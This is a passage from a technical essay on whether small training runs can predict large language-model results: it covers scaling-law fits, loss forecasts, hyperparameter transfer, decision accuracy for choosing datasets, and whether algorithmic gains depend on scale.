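| Also matching the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues' fit gave 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. The last layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, when the learning rate gradually rises at the start of training, was so long that the best small models would have finished training before it ended. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the decay of the learning rate, which turned out to matter little.

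Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the conflict more to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. The embedding is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song counted parameters the same way in Hoffmann's law, over Kaplan's range of model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Both explanations trace the conflict to details that matter mainly in small models. A developer following the Kaplan law would have seen nothing wrong in the small runs, and it took about two years for a better series of smaller runs and a large run to expose the mistake.

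Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their refit raised e from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both versions predict a loss of 2.53. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.79 and the refit 1.88. Under the refit, no amount of training could reach 1.79, because it is below e. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports values of 1.89 and 1.91 for e from the smaller runs in the same data, so e remains uncertain even for this much-studied set of runs.

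### Forecasts of large runs

Some long extrapolations have nevertheless been accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI based the forecast on a formula fitted to models trained with the same methods but at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's results. OpenAI reported that the formula predicted the loss "with high accuracy" and showed the result on a graph, but did not state the error.

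In 2026, the open project Marin published a more precise test. Its page *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which covers one model in the Delphi series, reports a forecast, registered in advance, of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. Forecasting used 300 times less compute than the run, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a 0.2% error at that size corresponds to a difference of about 10% in compute, though this conversion is rough because the models used different data. With such a forecast, a developer would notice if a run had gone badly wrong, but might not be able to distinguish two designs that differ by 10% in efficiency.

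A later forecast for Marin was less accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) describes predictions for a larger run that began the same year. Marin's own scaling law, which used only smaller runs and fixed e at 1.5, missed the loss by an average of 0.058, or more than 2%, at points up to 14.6% of the way through training. A forecast that also used measurements from the first 3.8% of the large run missed by 0.022. The run was listed as crashed on 24 September, so nobody could check the forecasts of its final loss. Measurements from the first few per cent of a large run can evidently improve a forecast a lot, but researchers have to start the run to get them.

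The successful forecasts each took one recipe (the combination of architecture, data and training method) and predicted how it would perform with more compute. But a researcher with a new idea has to compare recipes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) that small models often predict loss well across scale, but many predictions fail when the recipe changes. For example, several studies found that a scaling law held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

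### How small the small runs can be

Many researchers have concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are too small for reliable scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that these models only seemed too small because researchers had tuned them too little.

They trained language models of a standard design with 4 million to 268 million parameters, each on up to about 40 tokens per parameter. For each size, they drew seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes (4 to 34 million parameters) and fitted the formula to the best results. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions about the method and kept the 268-million-parameter size for the final test.

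With four combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but its forecasts were weak, and with 256 it was accurate. In the best version of the experiment, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character (a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens).

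Other choices mattered less. Picking the best settings separately for each amount of data halved the squared error on the test, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut it by 98%, but a rough law was visible without either. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lourie and colleagues were measuring how well the formula predicts loss, so this does not necessarily contradict Pearce and Song's explanation. The best division of compute between model and data, which Kaplan and Hoffmann disagree about, may be more sensitive to how parameters are counted.

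#### Why tuning gets easier

Larger models were less sensitive to their hyperparameters. The share of random hyperparameter combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The number of hyperparameters that effectively mattered fell from about two in the smallest models to one in the largest. Lourie and colleagues calculate that if 100 trials are enough when two hyperparameters matter, about 14 are enough when one matters, and nearly 900 are needed when three do.

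The figure of 256 depends on how widely they searched. They drew the learning rate from a range whose highest value was 10,000 times its lowest. A researcher who starts from settings known to work would probably need fewer trials. But a new design may need unfamiliar settings, and a researcher who runs only a few trials of it before comparing it with a well-tuned old design may reject a good idea. Automated researchers could run thorough searches routinely, since they would spend much less time on the coding.

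#### How far the forecasts reach

The test at 268 million parameters extrapolated eightfold in model size, or about 64-fold in compute. Lourie and colleagues consider forecasts reliable up to about a tenfold increase in model size, but advise against going much further. When they fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it because the estimates of e varied widely. Their largest runs used somewhat more than 10¹⁹ operations, so a frontier run of 10²⁷ operations is tens of millions of times larger.

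This limit looks stricter than the successful GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts would suggest. Those forecasts started from larger models, which are easier to tune, and Marin's largest used a three-hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI and Marin also needed to predict only one loss accurately, whereas Lourie and colleagues wanted to rank designs whose losses might differ very little.

### A test on a question with a known answer

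Lourie and colleagues tested their method on whether a language model's normalisation layers should go before or after each block of computation, a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a useful range. The original design put them after each block (post-norm), and later designs put them before (pre-norm). Pre-norm made training more stable, but the evidence was mixed until a theoretical analysis in 2020 explained the advantage. That advantage is greatest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test.

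The researchers trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 combinations of settings per size for pre-norm and about 512 for post-norm at the two smaller sizes, because post-norm was harder to tune. Then they made four checks:

- Both searches had come close to the best possible settings, though the evidence was weaker for post-norm.
- Pre-norm became much easier to tune as models grew. Post-norm improved only slightly.
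- Models with equal loss did about equally well on several simple tests, whichever design they used.
- The scaling law fitted pre-norm very well and post-norm less well.

Pre-norm had the lower loss for a given amount of compute across the sizes tested. For larger models, the law predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if the researchers estimated e separately for each design, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they assumed e was the same for both. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the law was most reliable.

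That is today's accepted answer, and the whole test took less compute than five training runs of a billion-parameter model. But the researchers knew the answer beforehand, and the formula alone would have supported either conclusion. An unsettled question would test the method better, because the experimenters would have to choose between the two assumptions about e without knowing which gives the right result.

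### How long the small runs take

If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. By Lourie and colleagues' figures, training one model with a billion parameters therefore takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

If a 34-million-parameter run takes two hours on one chip and chips work equally efficiently at every model size, the billion-parameter run takes 2,048 chip-hours.

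| | 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters | One run with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First result, 64 chips | 2 hours | 32 hours |
| All results, 64 chips | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| All results, 1,024 chips | 2 hours | At least 2 hours |

The small runs help because their first results arrive after two hours, even though the whole group takes at least as long as the large run on the same chips. With 64 chips, a laboratory can complete 16 rounds of small experiments during the large run and use each round's results to plan the next.

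With more chips, the large run also falls behind because it has to spread each training step over many chips, while the small runs don't need to exchange data with each other. The large run also trains on 32 times as much text as each small run. By the law that Bergsma and colleagues measured, its critical batch size would be about five times as large, so it would still need more than six times as many steps.

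Under the same assumptions, a laboratory with about 1,500 chips could complete a test of one design in 16 hours by running the fit and the final test at the same time. Fitting the law with 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes takes 1,024 runs but only about a third of the compute of a billion-parameter run. With 1,024 chips, it takes two hours. Lourie and colleagues' final test used 64 combinations at 268 million parameters. On 8 chips each, these runs would take 16 hours and together use about 12 times as much compute as the fit.

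At that rate, it could complete about 135 such tests in sequence during a 90-day frontier run. Research can still go no faster than its chain of runs, as the sceptics claim, but each run takes only hours when small models can test the change. Small runs leave uncertainty about larger models, and the compute needed to reduce it grows quickly. If the check uses a model ten times as large, each run needs 100 times the compute.

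### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A developer can't try hundreds of settings on a frontier model, because it can usually afford only one full run. So it needs a rule that turns the best settings for a small model into good ones for a large model. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer and do it in two main ways.

One approach is to rescale the model's calculations so that the best settings stay the same at every size. In a wider layer, each output is a sum over more inputs, so changing every parameter by the same amount moves the output further. The maximal update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, compensates for this. With common update rules such as AdamW, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the ratio of the new width to the old. If a learning rate of 0.008 is best for a layer 256 numbers wide, a layer 32 times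 as wide, at 8,192, gets 0.00025. The researcher tunes a single base value on the small model.

The other way is to let the best settings change with model size and fit scaling laws to them. Porian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size for models of 5 million to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each, and used these laws to choose the settings for models of up to 901 million parameters. The search used about as much compute as fitting the scaling law for loss.

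Marin combines the two by rescaling the learning rate with model size and multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the 600-billion-token run, this factor is 0.19, so the longer training alone reduces the learning rate to about a fifth of what it would be at 2.5 billion tokens.

Lourie and colleagues suggest that many transfer rules work reasonably well because larger models tolerate a wider range of settings. They had no consistent success modeling exactly how the best settings change with scale, and a simple model that ignored the change did surprisingly well. If models keep getting less sensitive to their settings as they grow, a roughly correct rule could be good enough for a frontier run. Their largest models had only 268 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation too.

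### Instabilities that appear only at scale

A transfer rule can also fail suddenly. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions, although the smaller PaLM models had no such jumps. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. A scaling law fitted to the smaller models would not have predicted the jumps, because it describes the loss of runs that train normally.

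In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that small models show several of these failures when the learning rate is high enough. In one of them, the attention scores, which determine how much weight the model gives each earlier token, grow until training breaks down. Larger models reach this point at lower learning rates. Normalising the numbers used to compute the scores prevents this failure, and Marin's Delphi models include this step. Researchers can therefore test a new design by raising the learning rate on small models of different sizes until they fail, and checking whether the larger ones fail at lower rates.

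This works only for instabilities that can appear in small models. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning gets easier, but that is little reassurance here because some of their comparisons left out the worst 15% of runs to exclude those that had diverged. König and colleagues point out that small runs alone can't establish whether a result carries over to a larger scale, so researchers have to train some larger models too. A developer can combine many promising changes in one medium-sized run and wait only once for all of them. If that run fails, the developer needs further runs at the same size to find which change was responsible.

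## Predicting capabilities and choosing data with small runs

Developers care about loss mainly as a guide to ability, but it is an imperfect one. Scores on downstream tasks, which test abilities such as answering science questions, are harder to forecast than loss. Developers can forecast a large model's loss accurately and still have little idea how many maths problems the model will solve.

On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, so any difference between their scores is luck. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters scored at chance level on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

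Scoring can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 25% to 45%. It now gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) concludes that forecasters also have to predict how probability moves among the wrong answers.

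These difficulties matter less when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes or architectures differ. A researcher comparing architectures therefore doesn't need to forecast abilities, because a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute. This relationship doesn't hold when the data change, so Lourie and colleagues recommend their method for research on models but not for research on data.

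*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows that a model with a lower loss can still do worse on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also contains code, books and papers. For a fair comparison, both groups' losses have to be measured on the same validation set, which is text kept out of training. When the validation set was C4, the same curve related loss to performance in both groups on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a description. When it was text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag even with a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, changing the validation set reversed which training data looked better. The likely reason is that training on code makes a model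 much better at predicting code, but not at predicting everyday English.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted how often scores improve smoothly as loss falls. They used results for 46 tasks from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. For each task, they plotted models' accuracy against their validation loss and sorted the plots by eye into six groups:

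| Behaviour | What happens to accuracy as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little variation around the trend |
| Noisy | Rises, but varies a lot around the trend |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling |
| Inverse | Falls |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The study also fitted a curve to each task, with accuracy rising exponentially as loss falls, but it used no formal cut-off for predictability because researchers might disagree about the criteria as much as about the examples.

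Results on the same task sometimes differed between projects. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in a second set of models, which were tested on a version with more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a clearer trend in Gadre and colleagues' models than in the second set, where the range of losses was too narrow for a trend to appear. MMLU scores rose in both sets, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise.

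The 39% figure therefore describes one collection of models and tests, not the share of abilities that nobody can forecast. Some failures may also come from faulty tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the software behind at least some of the original results had an incorrect answer key for SocialIQA, a test about social situations, and they left that test out of their analysis. Accuracy still rises in the "noisy" group, so a developer could expect improvement there without knowing how much.

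*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) reports better results. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a formula with two fitted constants described accuracy well for models with up to 17 billion parameters. A developer who scales up a single training recipe may be able to forecast many of its scores directly, but someone choosing between datasets can't assume that the same formula fits all of them.

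### Decision accuracy

To choose a dataset, a developer needs the right order more than the right scores. Researchers measure this with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of options that small models rank in the same order as large models:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order / all pairs.

Take four datasets with these scores:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 60% |
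| B | 41% | 62% |
| C | 40% | 55% |
| D | 36% | 56% |

Four datasets make six pairs. The small models rank two pairs in the wrong order (A and B, and C and D) and the other four correctly, so decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing would give 50% on average. The measure counts both mistakes equally, although the developer loses nothing by confusing C and D and loses two percentage points by choosing A instead of B. If the developer tested the two datasets that ranked highest with the small models at full size, it would find B and avoid that loss.

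*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured decision accuracy for 25 datasets that differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered and deduplicated. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on every dataset, with three random starting points for each combination. This made 1,050 models, though they stopped most of the repeat runs early. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter.

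In about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, the dataset that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Each small run takes about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so a developer can test all 25 datasets using a little over half the compute of one large run. The small runs don't depend on each other, so the developer can also run them all at once.

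Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and extrapolating, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. This is surprising, because a single-size ranking can't show that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size. The datasets' scaling curves did cross often, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the order of two similar datasets can be partly luck even at full size. For some datasets, billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point and data order had scores with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tests.

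The results also depended on the test. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave consistent rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the large runs. BoolQ gave useful rankings only from partly trained full-size models. MMLU was among the easier tests to predict, even though small models had scored at chance on it in measurements cited by Koh and colleagues. This is probably because Magnusson and colleagues had each model rate the text of every answer, which small models can do before they can reliably name the right letter.

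Rankings from the smallest models improved when the researchers scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer rather than by its accuracy. Decision accuracy then exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests with 0.01% of the large run's compute, enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters. But on two maths tests, the small models' rankings were still little better than chance.

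### Finding tests that give reliable rankings

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which tests are worth using. They defined two quantities for each test:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores / average of those scores.

Signal is the spread in scores among models of similar size, and noise is the variation in score among the last checkpoints of a single run. Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 40%, and each model's score varies by about one percentage point across its last checkpoints. The range is 10 percentage points, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10.

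The study by Heineman and colleagues covered 30 tests and models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. To measure decision accuracy, they used the *DataDecide* models, with 60 million to 750 million parameters in the small runs and 1 billion in the large ones. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it. A team can calculate this ratio from its small runs before training any large model.

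When models with 60 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of models with a billion, averaging each model's score over several checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may reveal badly made questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since MMLU has 57 subjects and chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

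Most of the larger gains came from replacing the usual score with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The table gives decision accuracy for using models with 150 million parameters to predict the order at a billion parameters.

| Test | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA | 55% | 80% |
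| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73% | 73% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 74% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 51% | 90% |
| Average of all 30 tests | 77% | 84% |

The gains on maths look better than they are, because decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and large models. The 90% on Minerva MATH means that small runs can be used to predict which large model will assign the highest probability to the correct answers, but not necessarily which will solve the most problems. Magnusson and colleagues saw the same difference on their two maths tests, where decision accuracy passed 80% only when they judged the large models by probability as well.

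### How fixed settings can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each model size and used the same values for every dataset, which is common practice because it seems fair. But a developer tunes these settings after choosing a dataset, so the best dataset is the one that performs best with settings tuned for it.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. The researchers compared DCLM, a well-known web dataset, with a version that had stricter removal of repeated text, training a 125-million-parameter model on each. The original dataset gave a lower loss and better test scores at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

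To explain the reversal, they approximated how a single training step changes the validation loss:

change in loss ≈ −ηa + η²c/2.

Here η is the learning rate, and a measures how well the update from the training data matches the update that would lower validation loss fastest. The second term, which depends on the curvature c, is the harm from moving too far in one step. With made-up values for two datasets, the loss falls by these amounts:

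| Learning rate | Dataset A (a = 3, c = 4) | Dataset B (a = 2, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Best for each dataset | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. The second term then becomes negligible, so small changes in the rate no longer reverse the ranking. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right. In the example, A ranks higher at a low rate, although B is better when each dataset has its best rate. The researchers proved that low rates preserve the right order in random-feature models, simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, but for language models the evidence is experimental.

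The researchers ranked 23 datasets using small models with 70 million to 125 million parameters, then compared the rankings with those of larger models tuned separately for each dataset. Including the tuning, the project took more than 20,000 training runs. With the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between the small models and GPT2-Large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters, was below 0.75. With the lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations mean that the small models ordered about 78% and 88% of dataset pairs correctly. Standard practice therefore did about as well as in *DataDecide*, and lowering the rates removed nearly half of the errors. On many individual tests and types of text, though, the usual rates gave correlations that were near zero or negative.

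The remedy also saves many runs, because a low learning rate requires only one run for each of the 23 datasets. Tuning the small models would take 5,888 runs if each dataset needed the 256 combinations of settings that Lourie and colleagues used to get an accurate scaling law. However, a model trained at a low learning rate learns little, and its loss depends mostly on how similar the training text is to the validation text, so the choice of validation set, which reversed the comparison between C4 and RedPajama, probably matters even more. Wang and colleagues tested target models of up to a billion parameters. They used each piece of text once, so it is unclear whether the remedy works when developers repeat scarce data.

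### Forecasting reasoning with small models

Reasoning is among the hardest abilities to study in small models. Koh and colleagues found that a billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, was noisy and tended to fall as the model trained on more text. Larger models trained on the same text improved steadily.

Their method, called rBridge, measures how well a small model can follow a good solution that it couldn't have written itself:

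1. A frontier model solves each test problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. The small model reads this reasoning and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it.
3. The researchers take the negative logarithm of each probability, which is large when the small model finds the token unlikely.
4. They weight each token by how confident the frontier model was in it, so that steps in the argument count more than formatting.

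Koh and colleagues first tested this on the *DataDecide* datasets, with small models of 3.7 million to 98 million parameters and target models of 1.2 billion. Decision accuracy averaged 80.8% across CommonsenseQA and a harder set of ARC questions. rBridge matched the accuracy of the five usual measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. Both tests are fairly easy. The researchers left out the harder reasoning tests because a 1.2-billion-parameter model scores too erratically on them to give a reliable ranking.

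For harder tests, they used a billion-parameter model to predict how larger models would improve as training on the same dataset increased from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. The table gives averages over six tests of maths, science, common sense and coding. Fit is the share of variation the fitted curve explains, and error is in percentage points.

| Measure on the small model | Fit, 13 billion | Error, 13 billion | Fit, 32 billion | Error, 32 billion |
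|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score | 0.30 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 19.8 |
| Frontier model's reasoning, unweighted | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Frontier model's reasoning, weighted | 0.87 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from using the frontier model's reasoning rather than from the weighting. Predicting how one dataset's scores rise with more training is also easier than choosing between datasets, because both models improve with training. Fitting the curve requires scores from a large model as well, so this version of the method can't replace a developer's first large run.

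rBridge came closest to testing a real decision when it used a curve fitted on one dataset to predict how a model with 7 billion parameters would score after training on another. It correctly predicted which dataset would produce the higher score on each of five benchmarks. Four of its predicted scores were within 1.5 percentage points of the actual scores, but on CommonsenseQA it predicted 54% and the model scored 45%. The five correct predictions are encouraging, but they all compare the same two datasets, so they don't establish how often the method would choose the better one. The 7-billion-parameter models also solved fewer than 4% of the MATH500 problems, so the result provides little evidence about the long reasoning that frontier models learn through reinforcement learning.

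Koh and colleagues suggest screening many datasets with models under 100 million parameters, then testing the best few with billion-parameter models. If compute is proportional to model size, as they assume, screening 100 datasets, testing five of them and training one 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 times the compute of the final run alone. Training a model that large on every dataset would take 100 times the compute of the final run.

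### Confirming a proxy with larger runs

All the estimates of decision accuracy come from target models with at most 1.2 billion parameters. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, so a frontier run of 10²⁷ is more than a million times larger. As König and colleagues warn, more small runs can't close that gap, and smaller models provide no evidence about an ability that appears only above a certain size.

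They also warn that a substitute for the outcome or the experiment can measure the wrong thing, even at the right scale. Privacy researchers, for example, often fine-tune a model on the same text several times instead of including it once in pretraining. This overestimates how much training data a model reveals, because repetition increases memorisation. Bits per byte and rBridge carry a similar risk, since a model can assign a high probability to a correct solution without being able to produce it.

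The larger runs needn't add a long wait to every research cycle. Once a team has shown that its small runs rank one kind of change correctly, it can test many similar changes before checking again. The initial check can still be expensive. All the *DataDecide* training took about 820,000 chip-hours, which would occupy 10,000 chips for nearly three and a half days. Before relying on small runs, a team should:

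1. Establish whether the change affects the training data. If it doesn't, the team can compare losses, after confirming on a few easy tests that models with equal loss get similar scores. If it does, the team should see whether the ranking holds on several validation sets.
2. Choose tests on which the small models beat chance and the options differ by more than the noise between checkpoints and between repeated runs. Smaller differences are ties.
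3. Repeat the comparison with slightly higher and lower learning rates. If the order changes, the team should tune each option separately or try a much lower rate.
4. Check any substitute score against real performance, using larger models that already have the ability.
5. Train larger models on several of the options, including some that the small runs ranked low, since otherwise it will never discover good options that the small runs rejected. Five options are too few. A random ranking has a 12% chance of getting at least eight of the ten pairs right. With seven options, the chance of getting at least 17 of the 21 pairs right is about 3%.
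6. Take the best few options to the next size instead of only the winner, and repeat the larger check when the recipe or the target size changes substantially.

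## Algorithms whose benefit changes with scale

A team that tests a few low-ranked ideas on larger models may still miss the best one. Some sceptics think this would happen often, because the most valuable improvements in the history of language models may have helped small models little or not at all. If the sceptics are right, automated researchers would need large training runs to find the next such improvement, however fast they worked.

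An improvement's gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. An improvement is scale-independent if its gain is the same at every amount of compute, and scale-dependent otherwise.

### How Josephson sorted past improvements

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) argued that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. For the post, Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago looked through successive versions of GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek for methods that kept appearing. They classed a method as scale-dependent if it appeared only in the largest models or gave its main benefit there.

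Most of the gains were estimated from published results. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was first tested on translation. The best earlier model for English to French had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and a small transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, at least a 20-fold gain in training efficiency.

| Method | What it does | Estimated gain | Class |
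|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones | 20 to 50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | 7 to 11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token draw on only some earlier ones | 4.8 to 7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less data about earlier tokens | 1, but 12 times faster generation | Dependent |
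| Rotary embeddings | Encode how far apart tokens are | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales numbers inside the network | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data within the chip | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster in practice | Independent |

Josephson estimated that perhaps 99% of all past gains were scale-dependent. But gains multiply, so it is more natural to compare their logarithms. On that measure, the low estimates in the table give a share of about 86%.

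*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, also reports experiments on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps with and without each method. The researchers calculated the gain from the number of steps each version needed to reach the same loss. The post instead describes a single model with 165 million parameters.

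| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Both scale-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the classification predicts, but neither beat the baseline. The supposedly scale-independent gains shrank, and the three methods together lost about half their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size.

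The measurements are also unreliable. FlashAttention changes how a chip does the calculation but not the result, so a gain of 1.06 must be noise. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a clearly lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should have been more than 1 by the paper's definition. These experiments add little to the evidence from published results.

### Whether small experiments could have found them

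Readers who replied to Josephson's post objected that small experiments only need to show that a method is worth scaling up, even if it helps a small model less than a large one. Training the small transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a 300-millionth of a frontier run of 10²⁷, and would now take a few hours on one H100 chip. The first published versions of mixture of experts and multi-query attention also used runs of only around 10¹⁹ operations.

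The replies also pointed out how little the experiments had tested. Sanderson and colleagues trained no mixture-of-experts model and did not compare the transformer with its predecessors. At first, the paper had results for only one scale-dependent method, multi-query attention, though it now covers sparse attention too. Multi-query attention is a poor test case because it is meant to speed up generation, and the experiments measured only training. Its main benefit, a reduction in memory use, is also easy to calculate in advance. Attention heads, the parts of the model that look back at earlier tokens, normally each store their own data. Multi-query attention makes them share one set, so a model with 16 heads stores a sixteenth as much of this data.

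A third reply was that a gain can depend on scale and still be predictable. If the gain rises steadily across a series of small models, researchers can extrapolate it just as they extrapolate loss. They could in principle forecast a large benefit at larger scale for a method that makes small models slightly worse.

One proponent of this defence accepted its awkward consequence that progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than the historical record suggests. If most gains grow with compute, much of the past progress in algorithms happened because developers kept buying more chips.

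### How much past progress depended on scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the standard estimate of how much language-model algorithms have improved, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed hundreds of published models and concluded that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They attributed about 20% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer.

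Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by adding up individual improvements. They trained modern transformers, older transformers without four later refinements, and LSTMs, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million.

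At about 10¹⁵ operations, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including rough published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

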